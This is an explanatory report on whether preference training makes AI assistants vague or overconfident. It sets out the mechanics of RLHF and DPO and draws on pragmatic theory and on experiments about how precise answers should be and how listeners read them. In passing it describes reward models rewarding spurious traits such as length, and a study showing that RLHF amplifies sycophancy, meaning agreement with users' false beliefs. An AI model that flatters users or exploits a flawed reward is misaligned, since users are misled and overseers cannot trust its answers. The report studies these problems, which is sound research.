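# Does Preference Training Make AI Assistants Vague or Overconfident?

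## Specific, vague and hedged answers, and how preference training works

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude begin as base models, which are language models trained only to predict text. Developers then train the base model further to answer questions, partly through preference training. People, or other language models, compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones they pick. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns from the human choices to score any answer, and the developer trains the assistant to produce answers that score well.

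Besides correctness, an answer's precision, confidence and length can sway raters. Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions about how this affects the assistant's answers when it doesn't really know. Some conclude that preference training produces vague, evasive answers, and others that it produces confident detail that the model's knowledge cannot support.

The first account goes back at least to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), in which OpenAI presented InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict this accurately, listed the factors involved, and then offered outcomes ranging from knocking the pumpkin over to obliterating it. The researchers thought the pumpkin would probably explode. They had told their raters to reward epistemic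 humility, and they suspected that the raters had therefore rewarded hedging and that the scoring model had learned this preference. This is an informed guess about a hand-picked prompt. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) suggests that vague answers also score well because they are harder to prove false, which gives raters less to mark down.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues the opposite, that preference data reward fluency and confidence and penalize restraint, because raters will often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over a hedged, accurate one. The argument is philosophical and includes no measurements of its own, but it fits a familiar kind of error. In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) asked ChatGPT 3.5 when a man named Mark Bils was born and got 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958 on different tries. The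 year was right but all three days were wrong, and "1958" alone would have been a correct answer. This doesn't show that preference training caused the error. Yona and colleagues conjecture that models sometimes put fluency, or a format common in their training text, ahead of accuracy, and a base model could do that too.

### One bridge, six answers

The two accounts are partly about different things. Suppose someone asks an assistant when a little-known bridge opened. The assistant assigns a probability of 40% to 1937, 80% to the 1930s and 100% to the years 1900 to 1999. Here are six replies it could give.

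| Reply | Years left open | Wording | Chance that the date is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1937" | 1 | plain | 40% |
| "I think 1937" | 1 | hedged | 40% |
| "The 1930s" | 10 | plain | 80% |
| "Definitely the 1930s" | 10 | emphatic | 80% |
| "Some time last century" | 100 | plain | 100% |
| A long paragraph with no date | all | varies | no date to check |

The second column measures specificity, or how many possibilities a claim rules out. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) defines this in terms of the set of possible worlds a claim commits the speaker to. A more precise claim has a smaller set, and refusing to answer is the least specific response because its set contains every possible world. Every world in which the bridge opened in 1937 is also one in which it opened in the 1930s, so the less specific claim is always at least as probable.

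How confident a claim sounds is separate from how specific it is. Speakers show how sure they are with epistemic markers, which include hedges such as "I think" or "possibly" and strengtheners such as "definitely". A claim with neither is a plain statement. Adding "I think" to "1937" doesn't change how specific the claim is or how likely it is to be wrong. An assistant can therefore convey doubt by hedging a precise claim or by plainly stating a less specific one. Jiang and colleagues treat these as alternatives.

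"Definitely the 1930s" is both coarse and overconfident, since it will be false one time in five. "Possibly last century" is underconfident. Expressed confidence should be calibrated, which means it should match how often the claims turn out true. Of all the claims a speaker makes with 80% confidence, 80% should be true. But Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, point out that a model which attaches 60% confidence to every answer, and gets 60% of them right, is perfectly calibrated and still doesn't help the user tell right answers from wrong ones. Opening every reply with "I think" doesn't help the user do this either.

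They also explain why declining to answer is a poor substitute for either kind of caution. In their simulation, a model gets 25% of its answers wrong and has a typical ability to tell which ones are wrong. To cut the error rate to 5% by declining to answer, it has to withhold 52% of its correct answers. For the bridge, answering "I don't know" would give up an 80% chance of naming the right decade.

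Vague answers can be long or short. The long paragraph might describe the river, the engineering of the period and the habits of local record-keepers, and never give a date. It would be a vague answer to the question asked, because it says little about the date that could turn out false. Yet it could contain a dozen checkable claims about other matters, so a study that measures detail level by counting checkable claims would rate it as detailed. Bharadwaj and colleagues give a shorter example, a reply saying that exercise helps with weight, supports health and improves well-being. A specific reply would name the loss of visceral fat and the resulting lower risk of diabetes.

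The pumpkin answer was hedged, vague and long. If raters liked such answers, we can't tell from this example which of the three qualities they liked.

### From pairs of answers to a score

The RLHF Book, a textbook by Nathan Lambert, divides the training that follows base training into three stages: supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates examples of good answers; preference training, which largely shapes style and other qualities that are hard to specify; and reinforcement learning on tasks with a checkable result. The bridge question could in principle be used in the third stage, since someone could look up the date and score the reply against it, but preference training doesn't require anyone to look up the date.

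Preference training begins with comparisons between answers. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and OpenAI generally told them to skip questions they lacked the expertise for. Language models prompted to grade or compare answers, called AI judges, now do some of this work. Lambert writes in *Preference Data* that the balance between human and AI comparisons behind the latest models is unknown.

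Lambert adds that the chosen answer is often just the better of the two. "1937" can beat "1952" even if the bridge opened in 1934. The record also omits how strongly the rater preferred the chosen answer. Raters for early versions of Claude used an eight-point scale to mark how much better one answer was, and the developers reduced these ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

The next step turns choices into scores. The usual tool is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

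P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), turns any number t into a probability. If the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of being chosen over B. A lead of 1 raises that to 73%, and a lead of 2 to 88%. If raters choose A over B 60% of the time, A's score must exceed B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A reward model is a language model adapted to output r. Training adjusts it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to a question changes nothing. A high score means that an answer would win comparisons, whether or not it is true.

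There is also only one score, which, according to Lambert in *Lecture 8*, has to combine helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the rater's psychology and the interface the rater used. Suppose a rater prefers "The bridge opened in 1937 and replaced an older ferry" to "I think the 1930s". The preferred answer is more specific, less hedged and longer, and the record of the choice doesn't show which of these mattered to the rater. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a case where the reward model picks up the wrong quality. Raters prefer detailed answers because the terse ones leave out important qualifications, but the reward model learns that length predicts preference. Training against it then produces needlessly long answers.

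### Optimizing against the score

In RLHF the assistant answers a large number of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Pushed far enough, this leads to text unlike anything the raters compared, where the scores stop meaning much. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The quantity that training tries to maximize is

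average score − β × divergence from the starting model

where the divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure) grows as the assistant's probabilities for its answers move away from the original ones, and β sets how much that costs. A small β permits a lot of drift. Developers still treat the learned score with suspicion: the training recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) puts this stage last, to shorten the time during which the model can exploit flaws in the reward.

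Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. They started from the known solution to the maximization problem above:

new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × e^(r/β)

Solving this for r gives the score as β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's new probability to its starting probability, plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only the difference between the two scores. The result depends only on the probabilities that the assistant and its starting model give to the two answers. The developer can therefore train the assistant directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

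The method is widely used. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes training on more than 200,000 pairs and lists Qwen 3, Llama 4 and Phi-4 among earlier models trained with the same method. The method can still involve a reward model. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes using one to score sampled answers to writing tasks, then building pairs from the scores.

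### How a small tilt grows

The solution that Rafailov and colleagues start from also shows how a mild preference among raters can become a strong one in the trained model. Say the starting model answers "1937" half the time and "the 1930s" the other half, and raters choose "1937" in 60% of comparisons. The score difference is 0.41, as above. With β at 1, the ideal solution gives "1937" 60% of the time, matching the raters. The share rises to 69% with β at 0.5 and to 98% with β at 0.1, the value in the Index SLM report. Even a preference of 52% to 48%, which would be hard to detect in a small sample, becomes 69% to 31% with β at 0.1.

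If the two answers are swapped, the same arithmetic produces an assistant that almost always says "the 1930s". The mechanics of preference training therefore support neither account, and the result depends on which answers the data favour.

Real training won't reach these figures exactly, because it works from limited data and stops before the ideal solution, but the general point doesn't depend on them. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that optimization makes a trait more common exactly when the trait is positively correlated with the weight e^(r/β) among the starting model's own answers. They study sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief, but the theorem applies to any measurable trait of an answer, including hedging and specificity. It also implies that optimization cannot produce a trait that the starting model never shows.

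The researchers also tested the prediction. They took questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 replies to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. The researchers then sampled several replies per question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement scored higher and fell on the rest.

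One of their results shows that counting wins can be misleading. Under gentle optimization, the average *log-odds* of winning determines what training favors, and a few lopsided defeats can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose raters compare an exact date with a coarser answer. In nine comparisons out of ten, they can't check the date, and they choose it 60% of the time. In the tenth, they can see that it is wrong, and they choose it only 2% of the time. The exact date wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds are slightly negative, so training would push weakly toward the coarser answer.

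Optimizing directly on preference pairs does not avoid these problems. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarizes research in which over-optimization of a flawed signal appeared with and without an explicit reward model. A reward model may also amplify a bias in its data before optimization starts.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Experiments with listeners show what people infer from "1937" or "I think 1937". The results bear on what raters might reward, but the experiments involve no training. Audits of preference datasets show what raters chose, but length, confidence and specificity vary together in ordinary pairs, so a correlation can point to the wrong trait. In controlled tests, researchers avoid this problem by rewriting an answer so that mainly one trait changes, then checking whether a reward model or AI judge scores it differently. These tests show which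 traits are rewarded, but not whether those rewards changed the assistant's answers. Comparisons of a model before and after training show a change in behaviour, but it is hard to attribute the change to preference training when there were other stages in between. Training runs that alter only the reward come closest to establishing a cause, at least for the models and rewards that researchers have tried. Measurements of released assistants show what users get after all the training stages, but the developer has usually not published the full process.

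## What pragmatic theory says an uncertain speaker should say

Pragmatics is the study of how speakers choose what to say and what listeners infer from the choice. Much of the field goes back to "Logic and Conversation", a lecture that the philosopher Paul Grice published in 1975. Grice observed that people in conversation usually cooperate, by contributing what the purpose of the conversation calls for and assuming that the others are doing the same. He expressed this cooperative principle as a set of maxims, two of which apply directly to the bridge question. Under the maxim of Quantity, speakers should be as informative as the conversation requires, but no more. Under the maxim of Quality, they should not say what they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for. The remaining maxims are to be relevant and to use clear, brief wording.

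Someone who knows that the bridge opened in 1937 can satisfy both maxims by saying so, but someone who half remembers the date may have to break one of them. In Grice's example of such a clash, two people are planning a holiday in France. One asks where an acquaintance lives, and the other replies, "Somewhere in the south of France." That isn't enough to plan a visit, but the questioner assumes that the other person is cooperating and so concludes that he doesn't know the town. Grice called what a speaker conveys in this way, without saying it, an implicature.

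So an uncertain speaker can give less information than the maxim of Quantity requires and let the listener infer why. Grice didn't specify how much less, since he put no number on "adequate evidence". If adequate evidence means certainty, the assistant in the bridge example can say only "some time last century". If 75% confidence is enough, it can say "the 1930s", to which it assigns 80% probability.

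### The Rational Speech Act model

Later researchers turned Grice's account into a calculation. In the Rational Speech Act model, which Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, set out step by step, speakers and listeners reason about each other in three layers. The bottom layer is a literal listener, who hears an utterance u and discards every state of the world s in which u is false:

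L(s | u) ∝ prior(s) × true(u, s)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The prior is the probability the listener gave to s before hearing anything, and true(u, s) is 1 if u is true in s and 0 if false.

In the middle layer is a speaker who knows the true state and chooses words for their effect on the literal listener:

S(u | s) ∝ exp(α × [ln L(s | u) − cost(u)])

An utterance is more useful when it leads the listener to give the true state a higher probability and when it takes less effort to produce. The rationality parameter α controls how consistently the speaker picks the most useful utterance. At zero, the speaker chooses at random, and at high values, the speaker almost always picks the most useful one.

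At the top is a pragmatic listener, who asks which states would have led the speaker to choose these words:

P(s | u) ∝ prior(s) × S(u | s)

Scontras and colleagues illustrate this with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker must pick out an object with one word, and says "blue". The literal listener considers the two blue objects equally likely. The pragmatic listener reasons that a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which applies to only one object, and so assigns a probability of 60% to the blue square and 40% to the circle.

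If the literal listener initially considers every state equally likely, the speaker's formula splits into three factors, which Scontras and colleagues match to Grice's maxims. These are the utterance's truth (Quality), its economy (Manner), and its informativeness (Quantity), measured as 1 divided by the number of states in which the utterance is true. Unlike the other two, the truth factor can only be 0 or 1, so the speaker never chooses a false utterance, however informative it is.

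Now take a listener who knows only that the bridge opened between 1900 and 1999 and thinks every year equally likely. The speaker knows that the year was 1937. With α at 1 and no utterance costs, the model gives these figures:

| Utterance | Listener's probability for 1937 | Information gained | How often the speaker chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1937" | 100% | 6.6 bits | 90% |
| "The 1930s" | 10% | 3.3 bits | 9% |
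| "Last century" | 1% | 0 bits | 1% |

One bit of information halves the number of possibilities, so narrowing 100 possible years to one takes log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits. "Last century" provides no information because the listener already knew it. Raising α to 2 makes the speaker say "1937" 99% of the time.

An informed speaker, then, seldom says "the 1930s", and a listener can learn something from hearing it. To work out how much, we need to know what a less informed speaker would say. Scontras and colleagues extend the model to speakers who aren't sure of the facts. Such a speaker tries to bring the listener's beliefs as close as possible to their own:

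utility(u) = −Σ b(s) × ln[b(s) / L(s | u)] − cost(u)

Here b(s) is the probability the speaker assigns to state s, and the sum runs over every state the speaker thinks possible. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which RLHF also uses to keep an assistant close to its starting model. If the speaker is certain of the true state, the formula reduces to the earlier one.

Suppose a speaker knows the decade but has no idea of the year. "The 1930s" matches this speaker's beliefs exactly. The speaker is a tenth as likely to say "last century" and never says "1937", so they say "the 1930s" 91% of the time. A speaker who knows the year gives that answer 9% of the time. If a listener starts out thinking the two kinds of speaker are equally common, then after hearing "the 1930s" they should be 91% sure that the speaker doesn't know the year, or 99% sure if α is 2. This is a quantitative version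 of Grice's implicature, in which a cooperative speaker who gives a coarse answer communicates doubt without saying "I think".

The inference depends on the listener believing that the speaker would have given the year if they had known it. If an assistant often gives a coarse answer when it knows the exact one, its coarse answers no longer show which facts it is unsure of.

### Why speakers who guess need a different rule

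The utility formula fails for the assistant in our example, which thinks there is a 20% chance that the bridge opened outside the 1930s. A literal listener who hears "the 1930s" assigns zero probability to every other year, so the divergence becomes infinite and the speaker in the model will never say "the 1930s". The same would happen if the assistant were 99.9% sure of the decade. The speaker can only say "last century", which gives the listener no information.

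So under the formula, the maxim of Quality requires certainty. Few real speakers could meet that requirement, and a rule that would keep an assistant from answering when it has an 80% chance of being right is not a very useful standard of helpfulness.

The infinite loss comes from assuming that the listener believes everything the speaker says. In *Lossy encoding of distributions in judgment under uncertainty*, Quillien, Bramley and Lucas (2025) model a listener who instead assumes that each outcome the speaker mentions is γ times as likely as each outcome the speaker leaves out. If an urn contains balls of four colours, γ is 4 and the speaker guesses "red or green", this listener gives 40% each to red and green and 10% each to the other two. No colour gets zero probability, so a wrong guess causes only a finite loss.

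With a listener like this, we can compare the bridge replies again. Say a claim covers n of the 100 years, the speaker thinks it true with probability p, and the listener ends up giving it probability q. The speaker can then expect the claim to bring the listener closer to the speaker's own beliefs by

p × log₂[q / (n/100)] + (1 − p) × log₂[(1 − q) / (1 − n/100)]

bits. The result depends heavily on how far the listener trusts the claim:

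| Reply | Listener gives it the same probability as the assistant | Listener is 99% sure of it |
|---|---|---|
| "1937" | gain of 1.70 bits | loss of 1.33 bits |
| "The 1930s" | gain of 1.97 bits | gain of 1.35 bits |
| "Last century" | 0 | 0 |

If the listener correctly allows for the chance that each claim is wrong, naming the decade is slightly better than naming the year, and both are far better than the empty answer. If the listener takes claims at face value, naming the decade still helps, but "1937" leaves the listener with worse beliefs than no answer. The harm from a confident guess therefore depends on how listeners interpret a precise date, which has to be tested by experiment.

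### What recipients prefer

The psychologist Ilan Yaniv and the statistician Dean Foster studied the choice between safe and informative answers from the recipient's side. Yaniv and Foster (1990), *Judgement, Graininess and Categories*, compares John, who promises to arrive at "5:00", with Bill, who promises "fivish". Both turn up at 5:15, but John seems later because he promised a more precise time. In one of their studies, participants imagined being a senator who had asked two aides to estimate federal spending on education. One aide said $20 to 40 billion and the other said $18 to 20 billion. Participants then learned that the answer was $22.5 billion and chose which aide to consult in future.

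In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) then ran three studies in which people ranked estimates by preference. One question was how many member countries the United Nations had in 1987. Participants saw the estimates "140–150" and "50–300", and learned that the correct number was 159. About 90% preferred "140–150", although only "50–300" included the correct number.

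The rankings fitted a formula that adds a penalty for error to a penalty for width. As Isengildina and Mattos (2015), in *Accuracy-Informativeness Tradeoff for Interval Forecast Comparison*, give it,

L = |t − m| / g + α × ln(g)

where t is the true value, m is the midpoint of the interval and g is its width. A lower L means a better estimate. This α is not the rationality parameter from the last model. It sets how heavily width counts, and Yaniv and Foster estimated it at 0.74. For the United Nations question, "140–150" has an L of 14/10 + 0.74 × ln(10), or 3.1, and "50–300" has an L of about 4.2.

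The error term divides the miss by the width, so it measures error relative to the precision the speaker claimed. For the bridge, if the true year was 1934, "1937" scores 3 and "the 1930s" scores about 1.8, so the decade is better. If the true year was 1936, "1937" scores 1 and is better than the decade, even though only the decade is correct.

Under this formula, a speaker who doesn't know the answer gets the lowest average L by giving an interval whose width is their average error divided by α, or about 1.35 times their average error. If errors follow a bell curve, an interval that wide contains the truth only 41% of the time, so a speaker who set out to please these participants would be wrong more often than right.

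There are reasons not to rely heavily on this formula. Isengildina and Mattos tested it on 39 students, who chose between stock-price forecasts with different ranges and prices. It explained about 21% of the variation in what the students were willing to pay. The students would also pay about $4 extra, against a reference price of $30, for a forecast whose range contained the eventual price. The original formula has no such bonus and treats a value just outside the range almost the same as one just inside. People may mind falsehood more than the formula implies, though the sample was small and the purchases were hypothetical.

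The people judging the estimates in the United Nations, education and stock-price questions knew the correct answer, but a user who asks when a bridge opened usually doesn't. Yaniv and Foster (1997) point out in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* that a listener can tell immediately how informative an answer is, but often finds out only later whether it was accurate. This delay encourages speakers to give precise answers, especially if they seek approval.

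### How precise people choose to be

In 1997, Yaniv and Foster studied speakers by asking three groups of students 42 general-knowledge questions. The first group answered as they would answer a friend in casual conversation, and chose how precise to be by picking one of several scales. Their intervals contained the truth 55% of the time, or 46% excluding answers that marked the whole range. The second group had to give intervals they were 95% sure of, but these contained the truth 43% of the time and were not significantly wider than the casual ones. To reach 95%, the typical participant would have had to make them 17 times as wide.

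The usual explanation for results like this is overconfidence. Yaniv and Foster suspected that people were also unwilling to give absurdly wide answers, even when instructed to. Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern, philosophers whose theory of guessing appears below, also argue for this second explanation in *The case for overconfidence is overstated*. But an instruction to be 95% sure specifies how to trade informativeness against accuracy. People who instead answer as they would in conversation have still failed at the task, and will mislead anyone who takes the 95% seriously.

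Still, people in all three groups gave wider intervals when their errors were larger, with average correlations between 0.71 and 0.82. A listener could therefore have used the width as a rough guide to the likely error. In the casual group, the truth lay more than ten interval-widths from the midpoint in only 1.8% of answers.

Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002) proposed that a speaker gives the most precise answer that meets some minimum level of confidence, say 80%. Participants answered each question at two levels of precision, then chose which answer they would give, for instance as an expert witness before a government committee. They chose the more precise answer about 55% of the time. Comparing their confidence in that answer with a single threshold predicted about 90% of the choices. When the researchers paid more for precise answers, participants lowered the threshold.

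The rule fails when the speaker knows very little. *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (Ackerman and Goldsmith, 2008) gives the example of someone who has no idea when Disney's *Snow White* came out. To be 80% sure, this person might have to say "sometime between 1880 and 1970", but people don't give answers like that. The researchers concluded that speakers also have a minimum level of informativeness, below which an answer seems ridiculous. A speaker who knows too little can't meet both this minimum and the one for confidence, and has to violate one of them or say "I don't know".

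The assistant in the bridge example could be in either position. If it requires 65% confidence and an answer no wider than a decade, "the 1930s" meets both conditions. If it requires 90% confidence, only "last century" meets the confidence requirement, and that is wider than a decade.

Ackerman and Goldsmith tested whether people give up their minimum level of confidence or of informativeness when they can't meet both. Twenty-four students answered 20 moderately difficult numerical questions and 20 very hard ones. They could make their intervals as wide as they liked and were told to be as helpful as possible to a friend. If they had cared only about reaching a fixed level of confidence, they could have widened their answers to the hard questions until those were as likely to be right as the others. Instead, they were right on 63% of the moderate questions and 37% of the hard ones.

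Some of that gap comes from people misjudging what they know. When the researchers later fixed the widths, the students were 58% confident on the hard questions and right on only 25%. But Ackerman and Goldsmith found that people also knowingly gave answers that fell below their own minimum confidence, most often when they knew little. They could avoid this by answering "I don't know" when that option was available. So people already give more precise answers than their knowledge supports, without the preference training that AI assistants receive. Critics see the same pattern in those assistants, and a base model could learn it from human writing.

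### What makes a guess good

*Good Guesses* (Dorst and Mandelkern, 2021) argues that it is often rational for speakers to favour informative answers. In its example, Latif has offers from four law schools. Of past applicants with the same choice, 38% went to Yale, 30% to Harvard, 20% to Stanford and 12% to New York University (NYU). Asked to guess where he will go, one can sensibly say "Yale" or "Yale or Harvard". It would be odd to guess "not Yale", although that is more likely to be true than "Yale", or to guess "Yale, Stanford or NYU", although that has a 70% chance of being right and "Yale or Harvard" has 68%. So people who guess aren't simply maximizing the chance of being right.

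Dorst and Mandelkern propose that the expected value of a guess is

P(guess is true) × J^(share of possible answers that it rules out)

A false guess is worth nothing, which avoids the infinite penalty in the Rational Speech Act model. The number J, which is at least 1, reflects how much the guesser values informativeness. If J is 1, only the chance of being right counts. For Latif, the best guess is all four schools when J is below 1.67, the three most likely from 1.67 to 2.80, the two most likely from 2.80 to 10.25, and "Yale" above that. Dorst and Mandelkern regard all of these guesses as permissible, but a good guesser can't name a less likely school while leaving out a more likely one.

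The best guess depends as much on the question as on the probabilities. If the question is "Will Latif go to Yale?", the better guess is "no", because there are only two possible answers and "no" is more likely.

If each of the 100 years is a possible answer to the bridge question, "the 1930s" is the best of our three dates for any J between 1.28 and about 2,200. That range is suspiciously wide because the formula uses the share of answers ruled out, and the decade already rules out 90% of them. The exact year adds only nine percentage points, although it doubles the information in bits. So the formula may undervalue precise answers to questions with many possible answers. In *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs*, Skipper accepts the general idea of a trade-off but argues that this formula violates some plausible constraints on good guesses, and proposes another.

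Quillien and colleagues think that a guess is a compressed summary of everything the speaker believes about the question, and that the trade-off is a by-product of this compression. Suppose you give Germany a 45% chance of winning the World Cup, France 40%, Brazil 10% and Italy 5%. "Germany or Italy" is more likely to be right than "Germany", but it is a worse guess because it suggests that you rate Italy above France. An empty guess such as "any country might win" is also misleading, because it suggests that you think the teams are evenly matched.

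The two accounts usually agree, but they make different predictions about guessing the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with five red balls, three green, three yellow and one blue. Quillien and colleagues predict that "red" and "red, green or yellow" can both be better guesses than "red or green", which wrongly implies that green is more common than yellow. Under Dorst and Mandelkern's formula, this can't happen, because anyone who prefers naming one colour to naming two must also prefer naming two to naming three.

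In two studies with 77 participants in all, Quillien and colleagues asked people to rate guesses about such urns. Roughly half the participants mostly rated guesses by their chance of being right, and rated guesses that named every colour highest. Compression best explained the ratings of 26 people, and the trade-off formula best explained those of 13. The simplest model, which uses only probability, fit the average ratings about as well as any, but even these didn't always follow probability. When an urn held nine balls of one colour and one each of three others, people preferred the guess that named only the most common colour, which had a 75% chance of being right, to one that named three colours and had a 92% chance.

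The split between participants matters more than which model performed best. Some people like safe answers even when they are uninformative, while others want the speaker to commit to a specific answer. Listeners may therefore not share a preferred level of specificity, even for a question as simple as the colour of a ball.

### When "around" is better than any interval

So far, being less specific has always meant naming a larger set with sharp boundaries. Speakers can also say "around 1937". Linguists call such an expression vague, meaning that it has no sharp boundary. This sense of the word is narrower than the one used elsewhere in this report.

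Égré, Spector and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Optimality of Vagueness* that vague expressions such as "around" can be more informative than any precise alternative. In their example, a guest is asked how many people were at a party. The guest is certain that there were between 40 and 100, thinks 70 is the most likely number, and gives an 80% chance to the range from 60 to 80. "Between 40 and 100" is safe but omits that 70 is the best guess. "Between 60 and 80" has a one-in-five chance of being false. "I believe with 80% confidence that there were between 60 and 80" is accurate but cumbersome. A listener who hears "around 70" can infer that 70 is the most likely number and that nearby numbers are more likely than distant ones, without ruling out 55 or 85.

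The effect comes from the listener's uncertainty about how wide a margin the speaker has in mind. Suppose a listener who hears "around 1937" thinks the margin equally likely to be zero, one, two, three or four years. All five margins allow 1937, four allow 1936, and only one allows 1933. A listener with no prior view about the year would therefore give 1937 a probability of 20%, 1936 and 1938 16% each, and so on down to 4% each for 1933 and 1941. "Between 1933 and 1941" would give each of the nine years 11%. If the speaker's own beliefs match the first set of probabilities, "around 1937" conveys them perfectly, while "between 1933 and 1941" falls short by 0.17 bits. No interval does better, because any narrower one would exclude years the speaker thinks possible.

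That gain is small, and it requires a speaker who is unsure and who thinks values near the named number are more likely than values further away. Someone torn between 1912 and 1937 would mislead by saying "around 1925". Égré and colleagues also expect the effect to be clearest when the listener has no strong expectations beforehand. The assistant in our example meets these conditions only in part. It considers one year clearly the most likely, but it also gives a 20% chance to years scattered across the rest of the century, and "around 1937" would hide that.

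The result seems to contradict the economist Barton Lipman, who proved that vague language can't do better than precise language when speaker and listener share a goal. Égré and Spector (2024), in *Explaining vague language*, trace the disagreement to two definitions of vagueness. Lipman counts a language as vague when speakers choose at random between words for the same thing, and random choice can't improve on always making the best choice. His proof doesn't cover Égré and colleagues' account, in which a vague word's meaning has an unspecified margin that listeners can reason about.

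### The right level of specificity

How specific a cooperative speaker should be depends partly on why the listener wants the answer. Égré and colleagues give the example of a runner who is asked how fast they can run the steeplechase. To someone who knows nothing about the sport, "very fast" is more useful than "11 minutes 12 seconds", even though the runner knows the exact time.

The best answer about the bridge's age also depends on why the listener is asking. A tourist who wonders whether it is older than her grandmother may need only the decade. A town council ordering a bronze plaque needs the exact year, and a mistake would be expensive, so a cooperative assistant should say that it doesn't know the year and suggest checking the records. In a pub quiz, where a wrong answer scores the same as a blank, the assistant should say "1937" at 40% confidence, and even at 10%.

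If the assistant knows nothing about the listener's purpose, "the 1930s" is the best single date of the three. It scores highest in the information calculation, whether the listener discounts it properly or takes it at face value, and in Dorst and Mandelkern's formula over a wide range of J. The case against "last century" is even stronger, because it omits information the assistant has.

The assistant could also give both the decade and the year: "the 1930s, possibly 1937". If the listener understands this as 40% for 1937, another 40% for the rest of the decade and 20% for other years, the reply is worth 2.56 bits, compared with 1.97 for the decade alone and 1.70 for "1937" alone, properly discounted. Combining a hedge with a coarser claim therefore works better here than using either alone, though Jiang and colleagues treated them as alternatives. The reply is only slightly longer, and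 it gives a listener who needs a specific year one to look up, with a warning that it may be wrong. The advantage shrinks if listeners ignore the word "possibly".

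## What listeners infer from precision and from hedges

In the bridge example, answering "1937" does more harm than good only if the listener ends up more than about 95% sure of the date. Experiments can measure how sure people become and whether a hedge changes this.

### Digits as a sign of confidence

Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014), in *Show Me the Numbers*, tested whether people take a precise number as a sign that the speaker is sure. In their first experiment, 187 undergraduates read answers to geography questions, supposedly given by other people, and estimated how confident each person was. The more digits an answer had, the more confident they thought the person was. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* gives the example of a distance stated as either 20.85 miles or 21 miles.

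In the second experiment, 163 paid participants played a game like the television show *The Price Is Right*, estimating prices with suggestions from an audience. Some suggestions were round, such as $60, and others were more precise, such as $63. When participants chose which audience members would advise them in later rounds, they preferred those who had given precise suggestions. Oppenheimer cautioned in InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* that some research in legal psychology suggests people become more sceptical of a speaker who was confident and wrong, though nobody had tested this with investment advice.

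Listeners have some basis for inferring confidence from precision when the speaker is human. Welsh, Navarro and Begg (2011) found that the number of significant figures in a person's estimate helps predict the person's confidence. The inference works for an assistant only if the assistant also gives fewer digits when it is less confident.

### Precise speakers seem competent but less likeable

Beltrama, Solt and Burnett (2022), in *Context, precision, and social perception*, asked what else people conclude about a precise speaker. In their example, someone says that a trip to the airport takes "forty-nine minutes", "fifty minutes" or "about fifty minutes". Participants rated the speaker on ten seven-point scales, which fell into three groups. The first covers competence (intelligent, articulate, confident, trustworthy), the second warmth (friendly, likable, cool, laid-back) and the third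 pedantry (pedantic, uptight). In the larger of two experiments, 810 people each rated one illustrated dialogue:

| Wording | Competence | Warmth | Pedantry |
|---|---|---|---|
| "forty-nine" | 5.16 | 4.15 | 3.85 |
| "fifty" | 5.06 | 4.60 | 3.59 |
| "about fifty" | 4.90 | 4.84 | 3.49 |

Listeners rated a speaker who gave the exact figure about a quarter of a point more competent than one who said "about fifty", but more than two thirds of a point less warm. They rated a speaker who gave the plain round number warmer than one who gave the exact figure, with no significant difference in competence.

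The setting may matter too. In the smaller experiment, the exact speaker seemed much more competent when testifying in court, but no more competent when getting to know new colleagues. The larger experiment didn't reproduce this difference between settings.

These speakers could plausibly have known the exact figure, so the ratings show how people react to someone who chooses to round. People may react differently to someone who doesn't know the figure.

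### People accept ranges but dislike "I'm not sure"

Research on advice separates doubt about oneself from doubt about the facts. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, ran 11 studies with 4,806 participants, who received advice about an uncertain event and rated the advice or chose between two advisers. Participants rated advisers who said they were "not sure" below confident ones. But they didn't mind advisers who gave a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or who said that one event was "more likely" than another. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, however, participants did dislike it when a confident-seeming adviser added "probably".

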